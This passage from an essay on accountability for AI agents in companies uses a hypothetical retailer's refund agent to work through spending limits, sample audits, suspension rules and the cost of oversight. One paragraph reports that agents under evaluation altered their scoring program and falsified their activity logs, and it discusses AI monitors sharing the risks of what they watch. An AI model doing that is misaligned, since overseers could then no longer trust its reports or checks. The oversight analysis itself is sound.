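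This closely resembles Jaques's hierarchy, except that an agent cannot be called to account in his sense, and someone else has to pay any money it owes. Contracts between companies specify who pays. If all three agents belonged to the retailer, there would be no contracts between them, and the chain would protect nobody unless it ended with a manager.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a person at the top of a chain of delegation cannot reasonably audit an agent several steps down. They propose "liability firebreaks", fixed points in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. Inside a company, stopping is more useful because it returns the decision to someone who has a superior.

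The signed statements are only as reliable as the agents that write them. *Who Can Say No?* notes that agents under evaluation in July 2026 altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. It therefore calls for a separate monitoring system to write the record. *Law at the Speed of AI* warns that if the monitoring system is also an AI agent, it is exposed to the same risks as the agents it monitors, and that detecting a problem does not by itself prevent it.

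All this checking takes time and computing power. Tomašev and colleagues accept that when a task is simple and low-risk enough, the overhead can exceed the task's value, so few retailers would want a chain of signed proofs for a $12 refund. They propose their framework without testing it experimentally, and many of its mechanisms are meant for markets of agents that are only beginning to form.

### How many agents one person can oversee

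Management writers use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates one manager can handle. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can oversee without tiring too much or making too many errors. They give no number, and the answer depends on the goal, the field of work, and how much reliability the organisation is willing to pay for. Critical work needs closer and more expensive oversight. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* also treats the right level of oversight as unsettled, especially where one operator supervises many agents.

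The number of decisions may be a better measure of the load than the number of agents. Forty agents that each decide five cases a day produce 200 decisions, which three reviewers can read. The retailer's single refund agent makes more decisions than fifty reviewers can read. The variety of the work also matters, since the head of customer service can set one policy for 5,000 refunds but might need forty policies for forty different agents.

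### McKinsey's division by type of workflow

The consultancy McKinsey proposes assigning accountability according to how much an agent does alone. Its *Accountability by design in the agentic organization* distinguishes two kinds of accountability. The person or team that puts an agent to work has end-user accountability and owns its output. Whoever builds, trains and adjusts the agent has platform accountability for its accuracy and safeguards.

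| Type of workflow | Who is accountable |
|---|---|
| A person leads and agents assist | The end user and the platform owner, separately |
| Agents lead, with people making critical decisions | Probably one combined role |
| Agents work on their own | Probably one combined role |

In McKinsey's example of a people-led workflow, marketing managers approve the emails that an agent writes, while a marketing operations specialist tunes the agent. The split works because a manager reads each email before it goes out. The refund agent works alone, so its two kinds of accountability would probably fall to the same role. Combining them is good advice for the retailer, whose trouble began when the team lead heard the complaints but the platform team controlled the instructions. However, McKinsey does not set out what powers the combined role should have or whom its holder would answer to, which is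 the guidance the retailer needs most.

Compared with Holmström's contract, the scheme is quicker to apply but gives less detail on limits, evidence and withdrawal. McKinsey advises companies on this kind of redesign and uses the article to promote its own organisation-design tool. The successes the article describes, such as a grocer whose agents raised revenue by 5 to 10 per cent, are business results and do not show that the division of accountability works. The article also gives no evidence for its suggestion that one manager with a small team could direct hundreds of agents.

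### The refund desk rebuilt

The retailer can combine these ideas. Suppose 400 of the 5,000 daily requests are for more than $100 and the other 4,600 average $30. Granting all the smaller requests would cost $138,000 a day, and the agent normally grants about three-quarters of them, or roughly $104,000. The retailer makes the team lead the agent's owner and adopts a short schedule.

| Term | Setting | Who answers for it |
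|---|---|---|
| Limit per case | The agent decides requests up to $100, and people decide the rest | The head of customer service, to the chief operating officer |
| Daily total | The agent can pay out $120,000 a day | The chief operating officer, to the chief executive |
| Sample checks | People read 300 random requests from each day by the end of the next | The team lead, to the head of customer service |
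| Suspension | The agent stops after three wrong decisions in one sample, or if a sample is late | The team lead, to the head of customer service |
| Enforcement | The payment system applies the limits, whatever the agent's instructions say | The platform team's manager, to the head of technology |

Each reviewer answers to the team lead for reading the cases properly. The team lead answers for the agent's decisions within the limits, and the head of customer service answers for the refund policy and for the team lead's work.

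The sample of 300 comes from a short calculation. If each decision has an independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that *n* random decisions contain no mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, the retailer needs that figure to be no more than 0.05:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

At an error rate of 1 per cent, a reviewer needs to read 299 cases, which takes about 20 hours. The number falls to 99 at 3 per cent and rises to 2,995 at 0.1 per cent.

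However, one mistake is a poor reason to suspend the agent, because even a very good agent makes a few. The head of customer service might, for example, accept an error rate of 0.1 per cent.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Chance of at least one in the sample | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 95% | 58% |
| 3% | Over 99% | 99% |

If a single mistake triggered suspension, the retailer would suspend an acceptable agent about one day in four. If it took three mistakes, the retailer would suspend an acceptable agent about once in 280 days and would still catch a 3 per cent error rate almost every time. The team lead can look into single mistakes without suspending the agent.

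The largest loss before suspension depends on how long reviewers take to check the samples. If a fault on Monday morning makes every payment wrong, reviewers may not finish Monday's sample until Tuesday evening, so the agent could lose two days' payments, or $240,000. Without the rule about late samples, a fault that began on a Friday could run until Monday evening and lose $480,000, because nobody reads samples at the weekend. Under the old settings, the agent could have paid out $1 million a day until somebody noticed.

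The $180 coats would now go to a person. But if customers claimed for $90 boots they never returned, at the same rate of 150 a day, the pattern would almost certainly show up in the sample by the end of the second day, after a loss of $27,000. Rarer errors can go on for longer. One that affects 0.1 per cent of requests costs at most $460 a day, but could add up to $168,000 over a year.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise a wrong refund when they read one. If they caught only four in ten, roughly the share of hidden defects that programmers found in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the chance of suspending the agent over the boots after the first sample would fall from over 99 to about 75 per cent. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. They recommend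 that companies rotate overseers, train them to notice fatigue, and preserve their knowledge of the work. The retailer could let its staff alternate between the samples and the 400 larger requests, which they decide themselves. It could also hide the agent's decision until the reviewer has made her own, because, as Mitchell and colleagues note, people tend to agree with an AI system's answer if they see it first.

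The daily total doesn't help customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, and could make things worse for them if managers treat it as a target, so the sample has to include refusals as well as payments.

### Testing the schedule against the four authorities

The team lead now has something like the power to appraise. The sample gives her evidence of her own, and she can respond to a bad result by having the agent go back to drafting replies for people to approve. This does not punish the agent, but it reduces the harm done by its next decisions.

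She regains only part of her power to assign work. She approves every change to the agent's instructions, including the platform team's, but the model still interprets whatever the instructions leave open. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers who set limits before handing over a task still felt they had little control over how the agent worked. One reason was that they relied mostly on prompts rather than custom instructions, which experienced developers argued directly affect the quality of an agent's work.

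She can remove the agent by suspending it, but this would create a backlog. The rebuilt desk's eight people could decide about 480 requests a day at the old clerks' pace, so more than 4,500 customers would join the queue each day. A team lead who expects trouble over the queue may wait for a fourth or fifth wrong refund before suspending the agent. The head of customer service therefore has to accept the backlog in advance, or arrange for extra staff, before the team lead can be expected to use this power. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take irreversible actions. Suspending the refund agent, for example, does not recover money it has already paid out.

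The power to veto an appointment remains the weakest. The team lead can test the agent before it goes live and refuse it. Holmström's contract would also require fresh approval after a model update, but the vendor may not announce updates. The team lead could check for one by having the agent decide the same 1,000 old requests every morning and comparing its answers with the correct ones. If the vendor's new version was more generous, she could suspend the agent the same day.

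The team lead still could not make the vendor restore the old version. The retailer might negotiate the right to keep a version for some months, or a clause requiring the vendor to pay for losses that an update causes, though a small customer has little bargaining power. Without such terms, she has to choose between the new model and no agent. She can reasonably answer for how quickly she noticed the change and how she responded, but not for the change itself.

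### Whether tight limits defeat the purpose

Companies buy agents to save labour, but every limit on an agent returns some of the work to people. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that effective oversight can be burdensome enough to undermine an agent's main value, its ability to work on its own.

The objection fails for the refund desk. Eight people read 700 cases a day (400 large requests and 300 samples), whereas the old desk needed about 84 clerks. The agent still decides 92 per cent of requests alone.

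More serious mistakes require more checking. The retailer would need 35 people to read 2,995 samples and the 400 large requests each day to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting an error rate of 0.1 per cent. If no error were acceptable, it would need 52 reviewers to read everything, and they would cost a large part of what the agent saves. Tomašev and colleagues similarly conclude that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes work may make a person cheaper than an agent. In such cases the limits do remove much of the benefit, because the agent seemed cheap only when the cost of checking it was left out.

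Limits can also loosen as evidence accumulates. Tomašev and colleagues would set low caps on transaction value for agents with a poor record and let agents with a good record work with little intervention. After three months, the retailer's staff would have read about 27,000 of the agent's decisions, enough to estimate its error rate closely for requests under $100. They would know much less about how it handles larger requests, which may involve different goods and more determined fraud. Before raising the limit, the head of customer service could let the agent draft decisions on requests of up to $150 and compare the drafts with her staff's decisions. If she raises it without that test because the queue is long, the chief operating officer should take any questions about the larger refunds to her before anyone asks the team lead.
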